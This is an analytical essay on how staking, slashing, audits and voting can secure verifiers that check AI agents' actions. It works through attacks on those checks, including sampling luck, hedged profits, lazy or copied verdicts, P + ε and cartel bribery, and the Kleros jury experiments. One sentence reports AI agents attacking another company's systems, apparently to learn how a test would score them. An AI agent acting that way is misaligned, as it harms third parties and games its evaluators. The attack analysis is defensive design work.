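The victim's loss can also be much larger than π. A deleted customer database may be worth nothing to the attacker and $5 million to the company. The test then shows that nobody has a financial reason to delete it, but not that the company is protected. Deb and colleagues call the stricter condition that no honest user loses money "strong cryptoeconomic safety."

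### The stake behind one verdict

Suppose a service has 1,000 verifiers with $200,000 staked each and draws ten at random for each dispute. A false verdict takes only six of the ten, who together have $1.2 million to lose. Advertisements for staked services usually quote the whole pool of stake, which here is $200 million. Even 60 percent of the pool, the same share as six of ten, is $120 million.

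Ethereum's "sync committee" of 512 validators is a real example. A phone wallet or bridge that cannot check every validator's signature can instead accept a summary of the ledger when two thirds of the committee sign it. In *EIP-8390*, a draft proposal to abolish the committee, Lion (2026) counts 901,505 active validators with 42.3 million ether between them and notes that Ethereum has no penalty for a committee member who signs a false summary. Kissling (2024) had proposed such a penalty in *EIP-7657*, warning that a dishonest committee could exploit a bridge that trusts it and perhaps take control of later committees.

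A penalty would help less than the size of Ethereum's stake suggests. The average validator has about 47 ether, so two thirds of an average committee would have about 16,000 ether to lose, or $33 million at November's price. A third of Ethereum's whole stake is worth nearly 900 times as much. Lion concludes that slashing would raise the cost of corruption only to the stake of 512 validators, and proposes a cryptographic proof that the full set of validators has voted.

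Random selection makes an attack harder to organise. To corrupt a committee after the draw, an attacker has to find its members and reach them in time, which for the sync committee means within about 27 hours. The alternative is to own many verifiers beforehand and wait for a favourable draw. In the invented service, an attacker with 300 of the 1,000 verifiers would get at least six of the ten seats in about 5 percent of draws. If starting a dispute costs only a $5,000 bond, 20 attempts cost at most $100,000 and give a better than even chance of success. The attacker must tie up $60 million, but the verifiers can vote honestly whenever they are outnumbered, so only six stakes are at risk. The loss is then about $1.3 million, far less than the $120 million that corrupting the pool seemed to require.

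A small sample can be good protection if the attacker has to commit to a lie before the sample is drawn. Bhatt, Shirazi and Stewart describe such a system in *Trustless Bridges via Random Sampling Light Clients*, and it now runs between the Polkadot and Ethereum blockchains. Someone who wants the bridge to accept a message first publishes a list of validators who supposedly signed it, which must name more than two thirds of all validators, and supplies one real signature. The bridge then picks names at random from the list and asks for their signatures. If fewer than a third of all validators are dishonest, at least half the names on a false list belong to honest validators who never signed. Each request then has at least a one in two chance of exposing the lie, so a false claim has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten requests.

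Bhatt and colleagues request enough signatures that the chance of a lie succeeding, multiplied by the attacker's gain, is less than the stake of the one validator whose signature the attacker had to reveal. With a gain of $1 million and a stake of $200,000, three requests are enough, because the lie succeeds at most one time in eight and the attacker's expected gain is at most $125,000. But slashing takes time, so an attacker could open ten sessions at once with the same revealed signature and continue only those in which the lie would succeed. The chance of success could then rise to 74 percent, with still only one stake at risk. Bhatt and colleagues fix this by requesting more signatures each time the same validator's signature reappears.

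They save work in checking signatures, though, and the validators on the list are all still supposed to have done the underlying work. If a service copied the design directly, two thirds of its 1,000 verifiers would have to re-run the model for each disputed action. An AI service uses a small committee to avoid this. It can copy the order of events, so that the operator commits to an output before anyone knows who will check it, but ten verifiers would still have less stake than 1,000.

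EigenAI's published design is unclear about its committee. Alves and colleagues describe the committee as "representing a supermajority of bonded capital" in one place and as small in another. Both descriptions can be true only if a few verifiers hold most of the stake.

### When slashing can hit the attacker and nobody else

In the examples so far, the attacker always loses the stake once the lie is discovered. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) examines when a blockchain can guarantee this for attacks that make a ledger contradict itself, as in the exchange example.

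Without a penalty, such attacks can be cheap, because the attacker only has to hold the stake for a short time. If capital costs 5 percent a year, tying up $1.2 million for a day costs $164. In earlier work, Budish made the same point about Bitcoin, where an attacker needs computing power instead of stake. Slashing is supposed to raise the cost from $164 to $1.2 million.

A penalty can also harm people who did nothing wrong. If an attack on Bitcoin destroyed confidence in the currency, the attacker's holdings and equipment would lose value, but so would everybody else's. Budish and colleagues call this "expensive due to collapse". They want a protocol that is "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse", or EAAC. Their definition holds market prices fixed, so a crash doesn't count as punishment. It requires that honest participants can always get back what they put in, and that after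 any contradiction in the ledger, the attackers eventually can't get back everything they put in.

Whether a protocol can achieve this depends on the network and on who is online:

| Honest participants | Message delays | Attacker's share | Is EAAC possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May go offline | Known limit | Half or more | No |
| Always online | No known limit | A third or more | No |
| Always online | Known limit | Less than two thirds | Yes, with slashing |

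The proof for the first row uses two groups of equal size that have never heard from each other. One is honest, and the other secretly builds a conflicting ledger. When the dishonest group publishes its ledger, a newcomer sees two equally plausible histories and can't tell which group was merely cut off. Any rule that punished the dishonest group would therefore punish the honest one if their roles were reversed.

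In the second row, the attacker communicates with two honest groups whose messages to each other are delayed. It sends the groups conflicting versions of events, and each group confirms the version it receives. If the delay has no limit, the attacker can sell its stake and leave before the groups discover the conflict, so even a general collapse in prices comes too late to hurt the attacker.

For the third row, Budish and colleagues construct a protocol that works. Every contradiction produces signed proof of guilt, and an extra round of voting ensures that all honest participants receive it in time. Stake stays locked for longer than the proof could take to arrive, which might be days or weeks if people have to contact each other outside the network. The honest participants then agree on a corrected ledger that excludes the stake implicated by the proof. The attacker loses at least a third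 of all stake, but an attacker that held half of all stake could still keep a third of its holding.

These theorems apply directly to Ethereum and help explain why it makes stakers wait before withdrawing. They apply only indirectly to verifiers of AI agents, whose false verdicts rarely contradict anything else they have signed.

However, the practical requirements are much the same. There must be evidence against particular verifiers, it must arrive before they can withdraw their stake, and whoever controls the stake must accept it. If the verifiers in the running example can withdraw after two days and proving a verdict false takes three, the cost of corruption is zero. A dispute over whether an investment was sensible fails the first requirement.

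Budish and colleagues also deliberately leave out what an attacker earns elsewhere. A protocol can satisfy their definition and still be profitable to attack, because they require only that the attacker lose something. Their theorems help establish whether αS is a real loss, but not whether it exceeds π.

### Hidden profits, hedges and other motives

Estimating π is much harder than adding up deposits. Anyone can see that the company's contract holds $1 million, but an attacker may also have bet against the company's shares or against a fund that the agent was about to support. Deb and colleagues include such bets when they define profit, but their final formula counts only the transactions that an attacker can reverse.

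An attacker who bets against the staked currency can profit from the same price fall that devalues its stake. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on cryptocurrencies, describes an attacker who owns some tokens, borrows others and sells them, then attacks the network so that the price falls and buys back the borrowed tokens for less. If the attacker owns A tokens and borrows B, and the price falls from i to l, the profit is (i − l)(B − A), so the attack is profitable whenever the attacker borrows more tokens than it owns.

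That formula assumes the attacker keeps its own tokens. If slashing takes all of them, the result is (i − l)B − iA, which is harder to make positive. If the price falls 20 percent, the attacker would have to borrow more than five times what it owns to profit, before counting any other gain.

Corrupting verifiers can be more profitable if they stake the verification service's own token instead of ether. One false verdict about a $1 million transfer is unlikely to move the price of ether, but it might cut the price of the service's token by 80 percent. If the verifiers would lose $1.2 million in stake, an attacker who gained only the $1 million transfer would lose $200,000 overall. An attacker who had also sold $1.2 million of borrowed tokens beforehand would make another $960,000 when the price fell, for a net profit of $760,000. Borrowing that much of a small token may be difficult, which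 provides some protection.

Attackers can also profit without committing any offence that slashing covers. In *Your Loss is My Gain*, Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2026) study pools that stake ether for many customers and give each a tradable token in return. Ethereum picks the validator for each new block partly by using random numbers that earlier validators supply. An attacker can reduce a chosen pool's earnings by withholding its number at the right moment or by displacing a rival's blocks. In their simulations, an attacker with 20 percent of all stake reduced the number of blocks produced by another pool of that size by about 8.3 percent. An attacker who has bet against the pool's token makes money if its price then falls. Yang and colleagues estimate that the chance of a profit is above one half for three pools.

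The simulated profits depend on a historical link between a pool's returns and the price of its token over the following 180 days. The correlation was 0.645 for Coinbase's pool but only 0.112 for Mantle's, and the 1,000 days of data contain only five separate 180-day periods. The attack is "low stake" only compared with the third of all stake needed to break the ledger, since a fifth of Ethereum's stake is worth about $18 billion. Still, Yang and colleagues show convincingly that a system can be worth disrupting even when it is too expensive to break.

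Borrowing can also weaken the penalty. *Why Stake When You Can Borrow?* (2020) models staking derivatives, which let validators borrow against the assets they have staked. Suppose each of the six corrupt verifiers has borrowed $150,000 against its $200,000 stake and can walk away from the loan. Slashing still takes $1.2 million, but the lenders bear $900,000 of it and the verifiers lose only $300,000, less than the $1 million they can gain.

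An attacker who breaks into the verifiers' computers doesn't lose even that much. With six stolen signing keys, it can approve the transfer, and the keys' owners lose their stakes. The attacker pays only for the break-in, and that cost has no particular relation to αS.

Some attackers do not want money. Deb and colleagues acknowledge that somebody may attack out of malice, and a competitor might be willing to spend $1.2 million to ruin the company in the example. A larger stake raises the cost for these attackers too, but comparing that cost with π cannot show that it is high enough to deter them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), AI agents that attacked another company's systems seemed to be trying mainly to learn how a test would score them.

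## Whether verifiers have a reason to check

Checking costs money, and when most operators are honest, most checks find nothing. We therefore can't assume that somebody will expose a false result, as we do when we compare stakes with profits.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose an operator gains G from a cheat, loses a stake of S if somebody detects it, and faces a chance p of detection. If the contract still holds the client's money at that point, the operator gets G only when nobody detects the cheat. Cheating then fails to pay when

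pS > (1 − p)G, or p > G/(G + S)

If the money has already gone, the operator keeps G either way, and cheating fails to pay only when

pS > G, or p > G/S

For a gain of $1 million, the chance of detection must exceed these figures:

| Stake lost | Cheat loses the gain on detection | Cheat keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 91% | Impossible |
| $1 million | 50% | Impossible |
| $2 million | 33% | 50% |
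| $10 million | 9% | 10% |

Alves and colleagues use both thresholds for EigenAI without noting the difference. Their formula gives G/(G + S), which applies when the contract can still cancel a transfer during the challenge window. The caption of their payoff diagram gives G/S, which applies when the action is irreversible. If the operator in the running example withdraws the $1 million before anyone checks, it loses $100,000 even if detection is certain, and is still $900,000 ahead. Alves and colleagues write that cheating loses money at "any reasonable challenge probability", but this holds only when the stake is large compared with the gain.

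The two thresholds are nearly equal for small cheats, but an operator can repeat a small cheat thousands of times. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) analyses an operator that secretly answers with a cheaper model and collects its fee before any audit. The operator keeps the saving even if it is caught, so the G/S threshold applies, and S is only what the slashing rule takes. Suppose the operator has staked $100,000, faces a 1 percent chance of an audit each round, and loses 20 percent of its remaining stake when an audit exposes it. The expected penalty starts at $200 a round and falls to $160 after one slashing, while the saving stays the same. If operators have a 5 percent chance of leaving each round, the initial expected penalty must therefore exceed the saving by about 4 percent to deter constant cheating.

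That correction is sound but small. But Shang and colleagues put the profit from cheating under EigenAI at 5.4 to 8.2 percent of honest earnings, which looks too high. Their formula gives about 1.8 percent even with the highest audit rate, slashing fraction and saving in their ranges. It also assumes that the first expected penalty just equals the saving. With the stakes they list, which are at least 1,000 times the reward for a round, the penalty is larger than the saving, so constant cheating loses money.

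Taking the whole stake at the first offence would remove the problem, and in their simulations it made every cheating strategy unprofitable. But it would also ruin an honest operator with a faulty memory chip. Shang and colleagues assume that an honest verifier carries out the audits, and leave challengers' incentives as an open problem.

### The verifier's dilemma

If a check costs c, catching a cheat pays R, and a fraction q of results are false, the average check earns qR. Checking is therefore profitable only if q is greater than c/R. With a $2 check and a $200 reward, more than one in a hundred results must be false. Once deterrence pushes cheating below that rate, verifiers stop checking and cheating becomes safe again.

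Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this the verifier's dilemma. They were writing about miners, who maintained blockchains such as Bitcoin and Ethereum and were supposed to check one another's transactions without pay. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) blame the dilemma for a split in Bitcoin's ledger in July 2015 that temporarily disrupted the whole network.

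Neither side can settle on one fixed choice. If the verifier always checks, it wastes $2 a job because the operator never cheats. But if it never checks, the operator always cheats, and checking becomes profitable. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side acts at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two choices. The operator cheats at rate c/R, and the verifier checks at rate G/(G + S).

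Suppose an operator gains $1,000 each time it cheats on a job, but forfeits a $9,000 stake if the verifier catches it in time. Over 10,000 jobs, the operator cheats on 100. The verifier spends $2,000 checking 1,000 jobs and earns $2,000 for catching ten cheats. The operator makes $90,000 from the 90 cheats that succeed and loses $90,000 on the other ten. The operator and the verifier both break even, and the clients lose $90,000.

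Raising the stake alone does not help the clients. With a $99,000 stake and the same $200 reward, the verifier needs to check only 1 percent of jobs to keep the operator indifferent between cheating and doing the work honestly. The operator still cheats on 100 jobs, and 99 of those cheats now succeed. Cheating becomes rarer only if checks get cheaper or rewards get larger. The service could increase the reward by paying the verifier more of the slashed stake, but if it paid out nearly all of the stake, an operator could expose its own cheat through a second account and get the money back.

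Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, study this game for optimistic rollups, which are blockchains that process transactions away from Ethereum and post results that anyone can dispute, usually for a week. Mamageishvili and Felten both work at Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum, a large rollup. In their model, adding a penalty L for a validator that misses a false claim lowers the equilibrium rate of cheating to c/(R + L).

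The expected loss from false claims can be small. In their example, a check costs $1, the reward is $1 million, the penalty for missing a false claim is $100,000, and the rollup holds $1 billion. Fewer than one in a million of the operator's claims are then false, and the validator misses one in a thousand of those, so the expected loss is about 91 cents per claim.

Adding validators makes the result slightly worse. A single validator checks 99.9 percent of claims, while each of twelve validators checks only 44 percent. The chance that all twelve miss a false claim is still one in a thousand, but false claims become almost six times as common because the validators have to share the reward.

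A company's $1 million transfer is more like the rollup than the $1,000 job. If a challenger receives half of the operator's $100,000 stake and a re-run costs $1, checking covers its cost as long as at least one action in 50,000 is false. But at that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a month would produce a reward only about once every four years. The wait makes no difference to a verifier in the model, but a real firm has to pay its staff in the meantime.

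The company also has its own reason to spend $1 protecting $1 million. Teutsch and Reitwießner likewise expect people with a lot at risk to check for themselves, whatever the reward. The dilemma is most serious when those who would lose money can't re-run the model or each have too little at risk to bother.

The same logic appears in the trading of machine learning models. *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (2026) analyzes a game between a seller and a buyer, and finds no equilibrium in which both sides make fixed choices when checking is cheap and effective. But almost all the evidence is mathematical, and real operators may be more honest than those in the models, or may wait to cheat until they can commit one large theft.

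### Planting errors

If verifiers stop checking because errors are rare, a service can plant some. Teutsch and Reitwießner designed Truebit, a market for outsourced computation on Ethereum, around this idea. The solver, who does the job, commits to the hashes of a correct answer and a deliberately wrong one. A secret number from the solver and the hash of the next Ethereum block then determine which answer the solver must submit. In about one job in 1,000, it must submit the wrong one, and verifiers who challenge that answer win a jackpot. Verifiers see only the hash of the answer, so they can't spot a planted error without doing the computation themselves.

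If checking a job costs $2, a jackpot that comes up once in 1,000 jobs must be at least $2,000 to cover that cost. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that clients would have to pay a verification tax of 500 to 5,000 percent of a job's cost, or $10 to $100 on a $2 job. The tax is high partly because several verifiers may check each job, and partly because they may want extra pay for such irregular income.

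Jackpots attract attacks too. A verifier could register many accounts to claim several shares, so Truebit halves the total payout for each additional challenger. But this lets an attacker who finds a planted error challenge it from a hundred accounts and reduce the jackpot to almost nothing. Honest verifiers may then stop checking, and the attacker can submit a false result of its own.

Teutsch and Reitwießner answer that verifiers should keep choosing jobs at random. With an average of five honest verifiers per job, an attacker would have less than a 1 percent chance of escaping all of them. This works only if verifiers trust that later jackpots will make up for the ruined ones.

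For an AI agent, a planted error might be an order to pay the wrong address. The contract must never carry out that order, even if every verifier misses it, so the service has to store the correct answer and reveal the test before any money moves. Planting an error is easy when the check compares bytes, because any wrong output works, but testing a verifier's judgement of investments is harder because somebody has to invent realistic bad decisions.

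### Random audits

A service can also commit in advance to auditing a fixed share of jobs and pay for each audit whether or not it finds cheating. The audit rate then stays the same when cheating becomes rare, which breaks the cycle. If cheating gains $1,000 and the stake is $9,000, auditing slightly more than 10 percent of jobs is enough to deter it when detection cancels the gain, and slightly more than 11 percent when it doesn't. At $2 an audit, that costs about 20 to 22 cents a job, far less than Truebit's tax. Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, propose such a scheme for AI models and report that honesty is the only equilibrium in which participants don't randomize their choices.

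A verifier can collect the fee without checking and report that all is well. According to *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), a bounded reward for catching cheats can't solve this problem if verifiers report only "success" or "fail". A lazy verifier who always answers "success" will nearly always be right. *VeriLLM* (2025) instead has several verifiers run the same job and compares their results. A verifier who skips the work would have to guess a whole output, and the paper's analysis treats the chance of a close match as negligible.

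EigenAI's committee votes yes or no, but the approved enclave software re-runs the model before it votes, so a member would have to break into the enclave to skip the check. The weak point is that somebody must first request a check. Alves and colleagues say that light audits, which can't lead to slashing, keep operators honest and "may be rewarded" from usage fees, but leave the audit rate to EigenLayer's governance.

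Another option, proposed by Shang and colleagues, is to audit an operator more often when its answers or response times drift from its usual pattern. They measured how detectable this drift is when open models of up to 14 billion parameters are replaced with smaller or compressed ones. In one of their calculations, this approach cuts the audit rate for an operator in good standing from 37 to 14.5 percent. Like the statistical tests for substituted models, it would do little about a single swapped address.

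Cheaper checks would help every scheme. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that opens only a few randomly chosen parts of a model's computation and reports that it cuts the time needed to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. If the total cost of a check fell from $2 to 2 cents, the rate of cheating in the earlier equilibrium would fall from 1 percent to 0.01 percent.

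### Paying for proof and punishing silence

Some designs pay verifiers for showing that they did the work. In *Proof of Diligence* (2024), "watchtowers" that monitor a rollup earn rewards for continuously proving that they have checked its results. The developers have deployed such a network. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that these proofs show only that a watchtower knows a hash of the computation, which it could have bought from someone else. *Proof of Diligence* treats such sales as collusion and pays whistleblowers to report them, but an operator that does the work once and uses the hash for ten of its own accounts breaks no rule.

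Anchuri and colleagues, who are also at Offchain Labs, calculate how many separate operators a reward can support. Let e be the cost of running the computation and d the cost of each additional account. If the total reward doesn't shrink as accounts join, an arrangement with one account per operator is stable only if the number of operators is at most

1 + 2d/e

Beyond that number, an existing operator can capture more of the reward by adding an account than a newcomer can by buying a machine. For Arbitrum with TRACE, a newer proof scheme, the limit is two operators if d is $0.91 an hour, as estimated. Making the proof cover 16 times as much data raises the limit to 29, but requires every account to do more work solely to prove attention. A reward that shrinks once enough accounts have joined would support 30 operators without the extra work.

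The same formula gives a discouraging result for the running example. Tying up $200,000 at 5 percent a year costs $1.14 an hour. If the processor that runs the model costs $2 an hour, the limit is two operators, although the company believes it has ten independent verifiers. If restakers accept an extra 1 percent instead of 5, the limit falls to one. Restaking is attractive because it lowers the cost of stake, but that also makes it cheaper to fill several verifier seats from one machine.

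A service can also punish verifiers who stay silent. Mamageishvili and Felten propose a puzzle for each claim, in which a validator must post a short response if a certain hash is below a threshold. Computing the hash requires the validator's private key and the correct result. A validator that hasn't done the work can't tell whether it has to respond, and it loses its stake if it gets this wrong.

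Suppose checking a claim costs $2, the stake is $1,000, and the payment for a response covers only the cost of posting it. The threat of slashing then makes checking a better choice than guessing if more than one claim in 500 requires a response. But verifiers will join only if they expect to cover their costs, so at a rate of one in 500, the service must pay about $1,000 for each required response, or $2 per claim.

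This puzzle needs a result that every honest verifier can reproduce exactly, so a verifier with a different graphics processor could lose its stake for honest work. A verifier whose machine goes offline at the wrong moment could also lose its stake.

Proof of checking also doesn't guarantee that a watchtower will challenge a claim it knows is false, because it may be unable to afford the challenge. Anchuri and colleagues note that to post a competing claim on Arbitrum, a validator must lock up at least 3,600 ether, about $7.5 million at November's price.

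### Copied verdicts

Copying another verifier's answer usually takes less work than computing it. If a verifier on Truebit challenged a job publicly, others would learn that the job probably contains an error and could join in for a share of the jackpot. Truebit therefore uses commit-and-reveal voting, in which verifiers first post the hash of a number (even for a challenge, odd for none) and reveal the number after the deadline.

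Bittensor is a network in which validators score suppliers of AI services and other digital goods. It rewards validators whose scores agree with the stake-weighted consensus. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large validators calculated that consensus from published scores and submitted it instead of evaluating suppliers themselves. They earned more per unit of stake than any single honest validator, because honest scores differ slightly from one another.

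*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), by the network's developers at Opentensor, simulated commit-and-reveal on 30 Bittensor markets, using about two days of real scores. A simulated copier with 5 percent of the stake could see only old scores, with delays of up to about a day. In 20 markets, a long enough delay pushed the copier's return below the median validator's, but in the other ten, no delay tested was enough. The return did not fall far enough in any of the 30 for the copier to do better by handing its stake to another validator. The comparison with the median validator also leaves out the evaluation costs that a copier saves.

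Copying can still work because yesterday's scores are often still right today. Bittensor's guide says that commit-and-reveal makes copying impossible, but it also says that nothing can prevent copying if the correct ranking hardly changes.

Verdicts on an AI operator change even less, because "match" will be the right answer almost every time. A lazy verifier can commit to "match" on every job and reveal it later without needing to see anyone else's vote, so delaying the reveal doesn't prevent it from skipping the check.

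Commit-and-reveal works better if verifiers commit to the full output they computed, which nobody can guess. The operator's output must stay hidden until all verifiers have committed, or they can copy it. Each commitment should include a secret random value, since identical outputs would otherwise produce identical hashes and reveal which verifiers agree. It should also carry the verifier's signature, so nobody can resubmit another verifier's commitment as their own.

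Even then, one verifier can run the model and privately send the output to nine others before the deadline, and all ten commitments will look independent. TRACE relies partly on data size to discourage such sharing, arguing that the bandwidth needed to send the full record of a rollup's computation can cost more than the reward. But a language model's answer may be a few kilobytes of text, which costs almost nothing to send.

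## Bribery and collusion among verifiers

Verifiers who share one machine's output may only want to save money, but the same coordination lets them agree to lie, and an outsider can pay them to do it. Slashing is supposed to make lying expensive, but whether it does depends on who loses stake when a false verdict succeeds. In some voting schemes, the honest verifiers lose theirs.

### A bribe the attacker never pays

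Suppose verifiers vote on whether a transfer is genuine. Each earns a fee of P for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. A verifier who expects the others to vote honestly does best to vote honestly too. In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) describes a bribe that removes this incentive, and credits the idea to Andrew Miller. The attacker promises P plus a small amount, ε, to anyone who approves a forged transfer and is outvoted. If the majority approves it, the attacker pays nothing.

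| A verifier's vote | Most others reject | Most others approve |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | P | 0 |
| Approve, with no bribe on offer | 0 | P |
| Approve, with the bribe on offer | P + ε | P |

With the bribe on offer, approving pays more than rejecting in both columns. Even a verifier who is sure the attack will fail should approve, because the attacker has promised to cover the loss. If everyone reasons this way, the forged transfer passes unanimously and the attacker owes nothing, though the attacker must have enough money to make the promise believable.

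The matrix leaves out the case in which one vote decides the outcome. If the other two members of a three-person panel split, the third earns P either way, because the attacker owes nothing if the attack succeeds. Even a slight preference for honesty would then decide the vote. Such ties are too rare in a large electorate to help.

Buterin considers whether voters could collect the bribe and still defeat the attack. If 51 percent vote honestly and 49 percent take the bribe, the forgery fails and the attacker has to pay. The group earns the most this way, but each member of the 51 percent would earn more by joining the 49 percent, so the arrangement breaks down.

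The same promise should work on Bitcoin miners. In 2015, they earned 25 bitcoin for a block on the winning version of the ledger and nothing for a block on a losing one. An attacker could promise 25.01 bitcoin to miners who backed the attacker's version if it lost. Bitcoin has survived anyway, and Buterin suggests that there may be enough altruistic participants to leave attackers unsure of success.

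### Why a price collapse is a weak penalty

Verifiers who stake a service's own token have another reason to refuse a bribe, since a successful attack may make the token worthless. Deb and colleagues test this deterrent at its strongest by assuming the token's price falls to zero. In their payoff matrix, S is a validator's stake and R is its normal reward. The attacker pays cooperating validators B₁ if the attack fails and B₂ if it succeeds.

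| With a price collapse and no slashing | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the bribe | S + R | 0 |
| Takes the bribe | S + B₁ | B₂ |

A verifier does better by taking the bribe in both columns if B₁ exceeds R and B₂ exceeds zero. Suppose the ten verifiers in the running example stake the service's token and earn $100 for a vote. An attacker could promise each one $101 if the attack fails and $1 if it succeeds. If all ten accept, the false verdict costs the attacker $10, while the verifiers' $2 million of stake becomes worthless.

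*Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) is more hopeful about Kleros, a blockchain court in which randomly drawn jurors vote on disputes. It argues that anyone who bribes half of the token holders must compensate them for the expected fall in the token's price. That is right for holders who decide together, because their joint decision causes the fall. But a small holder deciding alone suffers the same fall whether or not they take the bribe, so the attacker doesn't have to compensate them for it.

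Slashing changes the matrix because it hits only those who cooperated:

| With slashing | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the bribe | S + R | S |
| Takes the bribe | B₁ | B₂ |

(Deb and colleagues print the bottom-left entry as S + B₁, but they explain that the validator loses S in that case, which leaves B₁.) B₂ must now exceed S, and the attacker must actually pay it. On a blockchain where a third of N validators can break the ledger, the bribes total at least N/3 × S, or a third of all stake. In the running example, six bribes bring the cost back to $1.2 million, which makes the theft unprofitable.

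### Someone outside the vote has to decide who lied

In the slashing matrix, bribed validators lose their stakes even when the attack succeeds. This assumption is plausible on Ethereum for validators who sign two conflicting versions of the ledger, because any computer can check the evidence. Deb and colleagues call such faults algorithmically attributable, in contrast to faults such as censorship, which people have to settle by debate.

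*Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It studies slashing and a milder penalty that bars offenders from newly issued rewards, and finds equilibria in which bribery fails. But both penalties require proof of misconduct that anyone can check, including people who join later, and censorship leaves no such proof.

Re-running a model can expose a false verdict, but that costs the liars nothing unless the contract accepts a ruling from someone else.

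In Kleros, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), jurors who vote with the majority receive a reward, and jurors in the minority lose part of their stake to the majority. If the majority's decision is final, a coalition that wins the vote loses no stake. The penalty then helps the attacker, because a juror who expects the bribed side to win would expect to lose stake by voting honestly.

A larger stake doesn't solve this. If the running example used majority rule and took the whole stake of anyone who was outvoted, the attacker would promise slightly more than $200,000 to each verifier who approved the forged transfer and was outvoted. Six approvals are enough to win, so a failed attack has at most five approvers, and the attacker must set aside a little over $1 million. If the attack succeeds, the attacker keeps all of that money. At 5 percent a year, tying it up for a day costs about $137.

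Buterin still proposes large stakes because he thinks few attackers could make such a promise believable. That may be reasonable when the prize is small, but someone hoping to steal $1 million might well be able to raise that much for a day.

In Kleros, each appeal goes to a new panel with one more than twice as many jurors as the last, so three jurors become seven, then fifteen. The final panel's decision determines which jurors lose stake in every round. If an attacker bribes two of the first three jurors and an appeal reverses their verdict, the honest juror collects all three fees and both forfeited stakes. To outbid that reward, the attacker must promise about three times as much as without appeals. The larger promise doesn't increase what the attacker pays if the attack survives every appeal.

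A bribe in a late round can also undermine earlier rounds. If jurors expect the last panel to side with the attacker, those on the first panel do best by siding with the attacker too. Buterin notes that corrupting thousands of rounds this way would cost little more than corrupting one. Kleros draws all its panels from the same token holders, so anyone who controls more than half of the tokens can expect to win the final appeal.

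The remaining outside check is the market. Token holders can fork the token into two versions, one that accepts the disputed verdict and one that rejects it, and leave the attackers with tokens that few people want. *EIGEN*, the white paper for EigenLayer's own token, applies this idea to faults that code can't prove but any two reasonable observers would agree on. According to Eigen Labs' *EigenVerify overview*, such a fork would ultimately back every type of verdict, including those reached with help from AI judges.

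A fork can punish the attackers but may not help their victims. *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros* acknowledges that a successful majority attacker would still decide disputes under contracts made before the split. In the running example, the attacker would keep the company's $1 million and profit if the lost tokens were worth less than that.

### How bribed jurors behaved

In 2018, Kleros tested its court with real money in a game called Doges on Trial. Users submitted pictures for a list of doges, the Shiba Inu dogs of an internet meme, and jurors ruled on disputed ones. Anyone who got a cat onto the list would win 2 ether and a digital collectible. The organisers later raised the prize to 50 ether, according to LexDAO's *The Case of the 50 ETH Doge*.

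One participant, Tristan Roberts, offered jurors 0.3 ether to let a cat through. Roberts told CoinDesk (2018) that continuing to bribe them would have cost more than the prize. If the offer was 0.3 ether per juror, bribing a bare majority would cost 0.6 ether on a panel of three, 1.2 on a panel of seven and 2.4 on a panel of fifteen. Two appeals would bring the total to 4.2 ether, well above the original prize. For a prize of 50 ether, the same attacker could afford to bribe majorities through five appeals. CoinDesk also reported that at least one user seemed to have sneaked a cat onto the list.

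Attackers also tried P + ε bribes. Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* reports "a fair amount of resistance" to these bribes and to attempts to gather a majority of the stake. It also checks whether jurors copied one another, since each vote was public immediately. In cases without P + ε bribes, jurors cast 35 votes for the losing side, 11 of them after the outcome was settled. Random voting order would have produced about 13, so there is no clear sign of copying, but the sample is too small to rule it out.

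These results suggest that a bribe that should work in theory can fail with real people, but they are weak evidence about systems that guard large sums. Kleros' *Doges on Trial* reports that by late October 2018 jurors had cast only 905 votes, for 0.01 ether each. They were unanimous 155 times out of 189, as expected when the question is whether a picture shows a particular breed of dog. Jurors in a public trial may also have wanted it to succeed, and a firm that runs automated verifiers for profit may be less reluctant to take a bribe.

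Ordinary bribes can work. In *Bribery*, Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen (2016) had two people compete for a prize while a referee, whom both could bribe, picked the winner. When referees could keep only the winner's bribe, the bribes distorted their decisions. The referees had no stake to lose and no one could appeal their decisions, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much stakes or appeals would help.

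### Bribers, cartels and hidden owners

Selecting verifiers at random gives an outside briber less time to find them, although the briber can promise to pay whoever is selected. Secret ballots would help more, because the briber couldn't check whether verifiers voted as asked. But Kleros and similar systems use commit-and-reveal voting, which hides votes only until the reveal. Lesaege and colleagues concede that permanent secrecy is difficult when jurors' payments depend on how they voted. Slashing also makes secrecy difficult, because taking a liar's stake shows how the liar voted.

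Even if votes stay secret permanently, an attacker can offer a group bribe, which pays every voter if the result goes the attacker's way. Suppose half of 1,000 voters would give up an honest vote for $5. *MACI and group bribe attacks* implies that $5,000 could then buy the result, however strongly the other half feel about voting honestly. Slashing would raise that price, but only if someone could identify the voters who lied.

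Appeals are a better defence against an outside briber, provided the victim can pay for them. In Kleros, jurors' fees grow with each panel, so a rich attacker could keep appealing until an honest party runs out of money. Kleros therefore lets outsiders fund the side they expect to win in return for a share of the other side's deposit. Outsiders have little reason to do this if they suspect the next panel is corrupt too.

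A cartel of verifiers doesn't need to pay bribes, but it bears the full loss on its own tokens if its lie makes the price collapse. If six verifiers hold $1.2 million of a service's token and their lie cuts its price by 80 percent, they lose $960,000 and net only $40,000 from a $1 million theft. A falling token price therefore deters a cartel, although it does almost nothing to deter an outside briber.

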